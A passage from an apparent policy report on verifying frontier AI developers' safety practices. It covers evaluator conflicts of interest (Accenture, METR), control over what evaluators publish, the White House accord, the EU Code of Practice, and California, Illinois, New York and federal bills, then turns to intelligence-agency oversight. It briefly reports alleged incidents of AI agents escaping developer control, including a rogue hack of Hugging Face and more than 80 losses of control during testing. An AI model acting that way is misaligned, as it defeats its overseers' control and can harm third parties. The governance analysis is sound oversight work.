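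Accenture and Anthropic's other business together is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies adopt Anthropic's models. TechInformed reported that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and that tens of thousands of its developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture became the largest user of that tool. NPR reported that the press releases about the evaluation deal did not address the potential conflict of interest.

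If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, the firm could lose its evaluation contract. Even if Anthropic took the criticism well, Accenture's own customers might cancel projects that use Claude. Accenture has also promoted Claude. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, said in Anthropic's announcement of the business group that the partnership would let organisations "embed AI everywhere responsibly and at speed".

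Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could lose Anthropic's fees much more easily than a small evaluator could. It also doesn't depend on Claude alone, since it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But the managers of Accenture's Claude business may care a great deal about those fees, even if they hardly matter to the whole firm.

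US rules generally bar a financial auditor from any direct business relationship with a client, except as an ordinary customer. A firm with a joint business group like this one probably couldn't audit Anthropic's accounts. A pooled fund would take the evaluation fee out of Anthropic's control but wouldn't end the business relationship, as the fourth row of the table shows. Anthropic could also choose an evaluator that doesn't sell Anthropic's products.

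### The open letter's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, was among them. The Straits Times reports the letter's three minimum conditions for an evaluation organisation:

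- Frontier AI companies don't own or govern it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with them.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. It could meet the condition on payment, since nothing suggests that Anthropic has tied the fee to the results. But this condition is weaker than it looks. The plants in Gujarat didn't need to tie auditors' fees to good results, because auditors could guess that reporting bad news would lose them business. A stricter condition would also cover whether the developer can choose not to renew the contract after reading the findings.

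Anthropic set out its own conditions in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they also shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Because of its size, Accenture could plausibly meet the condition of financial independence but still fail the letter's stricter test.

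### METR's funding and its ties

METR takes no money from AI companies or their staff and relies mainly on donations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

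Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic stake helps fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR. Moskovitz said his shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Protos reported the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking whether it was true.

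Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, this link is much weaker than a fee. For it to bias METR, the funders would have to care more about the value of the shares than about the research they pay for, and METR would have to expect them to withdraw support over a critical report. METR has published strong criticism of Anthropic, including criticism of the company's survey of 16 employees. METR could reduce the remaining doubt by asking its large donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

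METR's dependence on access is a more serious concern. AI companies give it access to unreleased models and free computing power for its tests. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that hosted some of those companies' staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs a person's skills against their possible bias.

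SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises this candour but argues that METR would probably have to disqualify itself under the rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

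The last objection is the hardest for METR to answer by changing its own rules. For METR, *F* in the inequality is the value of future access rather than future fees, and only Anthropic can grant that access. A pooled fund wouldn't change this, but a law or long contract that guaranteed access would, because the company could no longer withdraw access after a critical report.

### Control over publication

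A developer can also influence an evaluator by controlling what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic's chief executive had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

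Ten days later, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the two higher tiers can publish without approval, and they can publicly challenge any redactions Anthropic requires. METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio is in the lowest.

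New evaluators start with fewer rights because Anthropic wants them to learn how its models work and build a relationship first. This is reasonable for security, but it makes gaining more rights depend on Anthropic's opinion of an evaluator's early work, which gives the evaluator an incentive to please Anthropic. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by stating in advance what an evaluator has to do to gain more rights, such as completing two reviews without leaking confidential information.

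METR's first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much depends on trust in the evaluator. The report says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

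Readers of that report know roughly what is missing, which is an improvement on earlier reviews, but they can't check METR's reasoning against the evidence. They have to rely on METR's competence and independence, so its ties to Anthropic matter more than they would if anybody could verify the report.

### Experts who own shares

Anthropic's ban on equity is easier to apply to organisations than to people. According to Infobae, METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, and someone who has left may be unable to sell those shares until the company goes public or arranges a sale.

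If an evaluator still owns $2 million of shares in a developer, a critical report that cut the shares' value by a tenth would lose her $200,000, perhaps more than a year's pay. Shares in a rival could bias her in the other direction, since she might gain from a report that damaged the developer. A rule that covers only shares in the company under review would not address this second bias.

Evaluators could sell their shares, give them away or stay off any assessment that might affect the shares' value. With the last option, the field loses some expertise, but only on certain projects. If the large developers go public, selling will become easier, and a developer could then reasonably insist that evaluators sell.

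### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the standard SecureBio used to report its shortened test of Astra, relies mainly on disclosure. Its questions for evaluators cover their conflicts of interest as well as their working conditions.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make a slanted report more likely to be caught, since readers who know about the conflict will look harder at the conclusions. It can also embarrass a developer into offering better terms. But disclosure doesn't change who pays the evaluator or who can end its access. Evaluators with the most to hide are also the least likely to adopt a voluntary disclosure standard, and readers may not know how much to discount a report whose author is friends with the developer's staff.

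Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. An evaluator that refuses such terms cannot test the model before release, but the company can ask another evaluator or release the model without the test.

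### When a public body should do the audit

One way to remove the commercial pressure is for the government to do the audit itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 study of nine industries, examined when governments do this and when they leave auditing to private firms. The nine cases were:

- airworthiness checks on civil aircraft
- approval of radio devices
- approval of medical software
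- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity at government contractors
- cybersecurity in the electricity grid
- audits of listed companies' annual reports
- monitoring of risks from financial products
- audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The researchers rated each industry on factors such as how severe and uncertain its risks are, how much it costs to verify claims and how sensitive the information is. They then looked at who developed the audit methods, collected the evidence, judged it and oversaw the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more of this work in industries with severe risks, sensitive information and a few large companies, such as nuclear power and aviation. Private firms did most of it for radio devices and annual reports, where there is a lot to check and an error usually does less harm.

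From these cases, the researchers drew a three-step procedure for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or the information is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
2. Decide who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
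3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of models, especially those that examine a model's internal workings for risks to national security. They would leave governance audits, most security audits, and simpler tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs to private firms under public oversight. A compliance review is close to what they call a governance audit, so on this view a private firm could check whether forty engineers used a model early. A public body would help judge how dangerous the model was.

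This division is sensible, but the study gives it only modest support. It describes how industries have arranged their audits and doesn't measure how well those audits work. Some of its measures are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to estimate public concern about an industry. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, but the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing's own employees when it certified the 737 MAX.

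Public auditors also need enough staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a country with a large AI industry, such as the United States, would need hundreds. An understaffed agency would have to ask the developer to explain its own evidence, and would lose much of the independence that justified using a public body.

### Would strict rules leave too few auditors?

Strict independence rules could exclude many of the people who can do this work. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered those they assess. Separate checkers can also fail if they don't understand the work, as NASA's safety staff did.

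This objection is strong against rules about people's pasts. A ban on former employees and their friends might exclude many of the people who know how a developer's tests can go wrong, and leave auditors whom the developer can easily mislead. The objection is much weaker against rules about who chooses and pays auditors. In Gujarat, auditors who already worked in the field reported more truthfully when someone other than the companies they audited assigned and paid them, so the reform didn't depend on finding new auditors with no connections to industry.

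Random assignment of auditors would need some changes for AI, because a lottery might send a biology specialist to assess a model's hacking skills. The draw could be limited to organisations qualified in the subject, and even three would be enough. A developer could have the right to reject one of them for a stated security reason. Alternatively, the body that runs the pooled fund could choose the auditor itself.

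Developers should be careful about restrictions that reduce the number of available evaluators for reasons other than independence. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would leave fewer evaluators available to each company and make each evaluator more dependent on a single client. Applying the restriction to individual staff rather than whole organisations would do less damage.

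The rules can also vary with the task. Matching the forty engineers' access logs to the date of the safeguards test takes little knowledge of AI, so a developer has no good reason to give the job to anyone who owns its shares or has friends there. Judging whether the fifty requests were a good test takes rare expertise, so it may be worth accepting a well-qualified former employee who has sold her shares and disclosed her friendships, and asking a second expert with different ties to review her reasoning.

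## What laws and public commitments require

Developers and evaluators have mostly negotiated the terms of outside checks between themselves. Governments have begun to set some of those terms through measures ranging from a one-page pledge to laws with fines.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

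1. Safeguards that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the safeguards work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the safeguards work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people who run the safeguards and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure problems are fixed.

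This is close to the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added. According to the National Law Review, the principle that management shouldn't be the only party to decide whether its own controls work is familiar from banking and manufacturing.

The four layers don't cover policy-setting. The auditors assess whether safeguards are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the safeguards are intended to do, so the auditors don't have to ask whether the fifty requests were a good test.

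The second layer also has the same team check compliance and fix violations. After finding that forty engineers had used a model early, the team could withdraw the engineers' access and tell the board that everything now worked. The external auditor might still report the nine days, but only if the company let the auditor see the access logs.

The accord leaves much else undefined. According to the National Law Review, it sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, doesn't require companies to publish the results, and doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the audited companies may end up writing the standards for their auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture could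 satisfy the third layer, because the accord doesn't bar auditors from doing other business with the companies they audit.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, and that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

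### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, divides the work more carefully. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet binding duties in the AI Act.

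Signatories have to allocate four responsibilities:

- **Oversight.** A board committee or another independent body supervises how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the risk owners and monitors them. This person can't also run research or product development.
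- **Assurance.** Someone such as a chief audit executive tells the board, or an equivalent body, whether the company's processes are adequate. Internal auditors support this work, and outsiders do where appropriate.

A company that follows this allocation is presumed to meet the requirement, and other companies may argue that a different structure suits them. The code separates operators from the people who monitor them, and both from the people who give assurance. But it would let a chief risk officer both write the framework and monitor compliance with it, as the Three Lines Model does. The people who give assurance would then have to catch an officer who reads the rules too leniently.

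The code also requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, both whether their framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and to list any breaches and the reasons for them. They must send this assessment to the EU AI Office, which also receives the unredacted framework. The forty engineers' early use would belong on the list of breaches. But the company compiles that list, so it could leave the early use out if it had decided that research wasn't "internal use".

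Outside evaluators have the narrower job of testing models. A signatory must have independent, qualified evaluators test a model for systemic risk unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the signatory searched early enough and found nobody suitable. The signatory picks the evaluators and must include their reports, where available, in the model report it sends to the AI Office. The public may see only a summary of the model report, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risks.

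Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying duties. The AI Office can also demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers matter more than how the code divides responsibilities within a company, because they let an outside body check what the company reports. It isn't yet clear how often the office will use them.

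### California's Senate Bill 53

Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer's published framework to describe "internal governance practices" that ensure staff carry out the framework. It leaves the choice of practices almost entirely to the developer. A developer could comply by accurately describing a system in which one officer writes the rules, interprets them and investigates breaches.

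The act's whistleblower provisions require a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. Developers also may not retaliate against these employees for reporting to the authorities.

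These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who noticed the forty engineers' early access would probably qualify. The engineers themselves might not, although they would know the most about what happened.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Nine days of early use that harmed nobody would probably not count as such an incident. Developers must also regularly send the office summaries, which they write themselves, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

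The Attorney General enforces the act but has no duty to inspect developers routinely. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. These staff could assess evidence about a model, but someone would still have to tell them where to find it.

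### When the company writes the rule and the state enforces it

A law that makes developers follow their own frameworks separates the rule-setter from the verifier, even if nothing changes inside the company. The company sets the rule and can change it, while the state verifies compliance and a court can settle disputes. If Bonta sued over the forty engineers, a judge would decide whether research counted as internal use, and the rule's author could only testify.

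It also gives the company a reason to write vague rules. If the invented rule required only "appropriate safeguards before extensive internal use", the state would have to prove that use by forty engineers was "extensive" and that the company's safeguards weren't "appropriate". A lawyer protecting the company would prefer that wording, even though a precise rule is safer and easier for staff to follow.

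There is some evidence that companies respond in this way, but it isn't conclusive. Many of the vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied predate the California act, so the act can't have caused all the vagueness. OpenAI and its critics disagree about why the company's newer framework omits some promises in its older one, but the state can't easily penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the older document.

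The fines are probably too small to explain much. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the act fully covers, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could cost it much more in lost customers and private lawsuits, and such a finding is harder to make when the rules are vague.

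California's ban on materially false statements limits this strategy somewhat, since a company can't claim to have followed a precise test that it skipped. But a loosely worded framework can still be truthful. A legislature could reduce the incentive to be vague by having someone other than the company decide what a framework must contain, or by having a separate body judge whether it is adequate.

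### Illinois, New York and two Californian bills

In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed Senate Bill 315, which would require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. California had dropped this kind of outside check. An auditor with access to the logs could find the forty engineers even if no employee had reported them. But if the auditor only compares conduct with the company's own framework, a vague framework will still be easy to satisfy. The auditor could at least list the commitments that were too vague to check.

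New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A permanent office could learn how each company interprets its own rules, while a prosecutor who gets involved only after an incident would have to work that out from scratch.

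Two bills from California's 2025–26 session deal with verifiers. In its early form, Senate Bill 813 would have the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct, and restrict auditors from taking jobs with companies they have recently audited. The job restriction resembles the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose. The bill would work only if another law required someone to hire an auditor.

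### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes the clearest legal separation between adherence and adequacy. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

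Developers would still write their own frameworks, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements and review them every year. The bill also creates two outside checks.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs one** | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
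| **Main question** | Did the developer substantially comply with its framework? | Do the framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| **Who does it** | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department that has shown its independence from the AI industry |
| **Who chooses** | The developer | The developer, from the licensed organisations |
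| **How often** | Every year | At least every six months |
| **Who gets the report** | The developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to officials | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy within 30 days |

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes the division similarly, saying that the licensed verifier judges whether the framework would be adequate if followed and the auditor certifies that the developer followed it. The bill itself separates the two roles less strictly. The report that the developer sends the government also includes a licensed verifier's conclusions on compliance, and the bill doesn't require the auditor and the verifier to be different organisations.

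Both would have much better access than most evaluators have today, including to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. An auditor would have to describe any material departure from the framework and assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. The audit would therefore examine arrangements like Anthropic's, in which one officer performs several functions.

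#### The verifier's incentives

The developer pays the compliance auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the results. As in Gujarat, an auditor could still suspect that it would lose next year's contract if it reported problems. Licensed verifiers have a stronger reason to report them, because the Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out not to have kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. The exception is when the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

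The threat of losing a licence should discourage lenient reports. It could also encourage a verifier to list every conceivable weakness, so that it can later point to the right one. The bill also weakens the deterrent against lenient reports by protecting licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone who was seriously injured could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it.

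The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. This would work best if the department used a different verifier, which the bill doesn't require.

A verifier would still review some of its own work. It proposes its own tests and benchmarks when it applies for a licence. It also recommends corrections to a developer's framework, gives an opinion on the developer's response, and returns within six months to assess the result. It could limit this self-review by leaving the developer to design the corrections.

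The legal standard also leaves the verifier a lot of discretion, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about how much medical progress would justify a small chance of a major cyberattack. The Commerce Department would set safety policy by licensing one method rather than another, without having to state the acceptable level of risk.

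#### What would follow a breach

A developer that broke its own framework could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Nine days of early use could cost up to $9 million if a court treated it as one continuing violation. Both the federal government and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive reports could sue.

The bill is weaker when a framework is inadequate. A developer could be fined for refusing the verifier access or failing to respond to its report, but not separately for leaving a weakness unfixed. The Commerce Department could write rules about when developers must correct weaknesses. Otherwise, the main remedy is an emergency order to restrict or suspend a model, which requires an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72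 hours.

Fathom (2026), which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The criticism is persuasive, particularly from a supporter, because a verifier could report for two years that a developer's internal testing was unsafe, and the government might have no clear power to intervene until an attack was close. OpenAI also backs mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

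The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk. This could override much of the legislation passed by California, Illinois and New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft in which the ban on state laws lasted three years. In the introduced version, the ban has no end date. That version also lacks the draft's whistleblower protections, although California's own protections might survive because they fall outside the three areas.

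If the bill passed in this form, developers would have an outside auditor and a licensed assessor to judge adequacy. But a state like Illinois could lose its own audits, which would otherwise give a second government's view of whether the federal system was working.

### The California suit and the FTC inquiry

General laws apply regardless of what a developer wrote in its framework. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and development, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

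Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and accountability (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, a central question for internal oversight is who knew about those incidents and whether they told the board's safety committee. The suit names as defendants both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes that committee.

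OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

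California is seeking $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If the court agreed, it would be setting safety rules for OpenAI directly, and someone would have to verify that the company followed them. The order could name an independent monitor who reports to the court, but a settlement could instead let OpenAI certify its own compliance.

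Bonta alleges in the suit that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, a company that signed the voluntary White House accord and falsely claimed to have independent auditors might face a similar claim, even though the accord itself is unenforceable.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and false claims about following a safety framework could count as deception. The investigation is not evidence that any of the developers broke the law.

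### Comparison of the instruments

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the rules | Who verifies, and who chooses them | Who sees the result | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Signed; voluntary | Not specified | Internal team and external auditor, chosen by the company | Board committee | No legal penalty |
| **EU Code of Practice** | In effect for signatories | Company, within the code's requirements | Internal assurance; outside model testers chosen by the company; EU AI Office | Board and AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Fines under the AI Act |
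| **California SB 53** | In force | Company | No outside auditor required; Attorney General investigates | Directors see whistleblower reports; state receives incident reports and risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **California SB 813** | Bill from the 2025–26 session | Certifying organisations, under state supervision | Certifiers designated by the Attorney General (early version) | Mainly the developer and the state | Loss of certification and its legal benefits |
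| **California AB 1405** | Bill from the 2025–26 session | Sets rules for auditors, not developers | Auditors enrolled with the state | State receives complaints about auditors | Action against the auditor |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Passed by the legislature | Company | Independent auditor, every year from 2028 | No audit due before 2028 | No audit finding possible before 2028 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Company | New state oversight office | State receives incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
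| **FRONTIER Act** | Bill in the House | Company, within federal minimum requirements | Auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier, both chosen by the company | Government, with redacted copies for the public | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders for imminent risks |

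## Control and oversight of intelligence agencies

Democracies have experience of checking powerful organisations that have good reasons for keeping secrets. Until the mid-1970s, nearly all democracies left control of their intelligence agencies to the government of the day. Born and Leigh, in *Democratic Accountability of Intelligence Services*, describe how scandals changed this, beginning in the United States, where agencies had spied on people protesting against the Vietnam War. Congress gave itself a central role in overseeing the agencies. Australia and Canada made similar reforms, and many other countries followed.

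An intelligence agency that answers only to itself may break the law undetected, but if it answers only to a minister, it may end up spying on that minister's opponents. To guard against both dangers, the reformers needed an elected official to direct the agency and someone else to oversee both the agency and that official.

### What the terms mean

*Making Intelligence Accountable*, a 2005 guide by the same two scholars for DCAF, a research centre in Geneva, divides responsibility for intelligence agencies between government and parliament. The government controls the agencies by giving them tasks, priorities and money. Parliament oversees them by passing laws, approving the budget and holding inquiries after scandals. The aim is to protect the agencies from political abuse without cutting them off from the government.

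DCAF's guide *Intelligence Oversight* defines control as the power to direct an organisation's policies and activities, for example by making its rules, and oversight as verifying whether people follow those rules. These definitions closely match policy-setting and compliance verification at an AI developer. According to the guide, not all governments separate control from oversight, so some oversight bodies also have a degree of control.

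An issue paper for the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights (2015) defines "control" as having a direct say in whether or how an agency does something. By that definition, a judge who can refuse a phone-tapping warrant has some control over the agency, even though she never tells it whom to investigate. Prior approval therefore falls between directing an agency and checking its conduct.

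The Venice Commission is the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Its *Update of the 2007 Report on the Democratic Oversight* (2015) says that "taskers", the officials who ask an agency for intelligence, should not count as an external check on it. For example, a trade ministry that wants to know what a foreign company is planning is unlikely to object to how the agency finds out.

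Canadians distinguish "review" from "oversight". The Arar Commission, which investigated Canadian officials' role in a citizen's imprisonment and torture in Syria, explained in 2006 that a review body is independent, examines past conduct and makes recommendations, while an oversight body belongs to the chain of command and shares responsibility for what the agency does. Since 2019 Canada has had both an Intelligence Commissioner, who must approve certain activities before they begin, and a separate agency that reviews past activities. Canadians would use "review" for most of what European writers call oversight, so it is safer to compare these bodies by their powers than by their names.

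### Norway's ban on consultation

Norway's parliament, the Storting, set up the EOS Committee in 1996 to oversee the country's secret services. That same year the Lund Commission, an official inquiry, found that the security police had carried out widespread illegal surveillance of the political left, according to Norway's State Administration Database.

The Storting, Norway's parliament, elects the EOS Committee's seven members. It can order the committee to investigate a particular matter, but the committee is otherwise independent of parliament and government. The committee's *EOS annual report 2024* (2025) states that it examines individual cases and operations after the event, and that it may not instruct the intelligence services or be used by them for consultations. Its *Annual Report 2019* (2020) adds that the services can't use it for "prior approval". The committee also doesn't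 review how effective the services are or how they set priorities, which are the responsibility of those who direct them.

Under the Norwegian rule, a lawyer at one of the services has to decide for herself whether a planned phone tap is legal, and the committee remains free to say that she was wrong. If the committee instead advised her that the tap was legal and the target later complained, the committee would have to judge its own advice.

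The committee may still ask about ongoing operations, give its opinion of them, and request that a service take particular measures. Such an opinion is very close to advice. The rule mainly prevents the service from initiating these discussions, so it can't get the committee's approval in advance and cite it later as a defence.

The disadvantage is that Norway's EOS Committee can criticise an illegal operation but can't stop it. The committee pointed out this limit in its *Consultation submission new intelligence service act* (2019), when the government wanted to give the foreign intelligence service new legal powers. It doubted that anyone had thought broadly enough about the model of oversight those powers would need. The act that Norway passed in 2020 requires a court's permission for bulk collection of communications, and the committee can ask the court to halt the collection but can't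 halt it itself.

### Sweden's inspectorate

Sweden's signals intelligence agency intercepts large volumes of messages that cross the border and searches them with "selectors", such as keywords or telephone numbers. A special court must authorise this in advance, and a separate body, the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, then supervises the agency.

The inspectorate looks independent on paper. The government appoints its board for terms of at least four years. The president and vice-president must be current or former permanent judges, and the other members come from candidates proposed by the parties in parliament. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the inspectorate was an independent body.

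They objected to the inspectorate's combination of duties. It took or authorised operational decisions about access to cables, the use of selectors and the destruction of intercepted material. It also investigated complaints from people who suspected that the agency had intercepted their messages. It might therefore have to assess its own earlier decisions, which the European Court of Human Rights thought could create a "temptation to overlook an omission or misconduct" to avoid criticism.

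The judges didn't find that the inspectorate had ever given in to this temptation. They also considered several safeguards that might have made up for the problem:

- Sweden's National Audit Office could audit the inspectorate. But the government gave no evidence that it had ever audited the handling of complaints, and nothing obliged it to.
- People could complain to the parliamentary ombudsmen or the Chancellor of Justice. Few seemed to have done so about bulk interception, and neither offered a procedure that ended in a reasoned and binding decision.
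- The inspectorate could have explained its decisions, but it told complainants nothing about what it had found. Published reasons would have shown how it was interpreting the law.

Britain has a tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance and publishes its legal rulings. The European Court of Human Rights took the tribunal as evidence that such oversight is possible despite secrecy.

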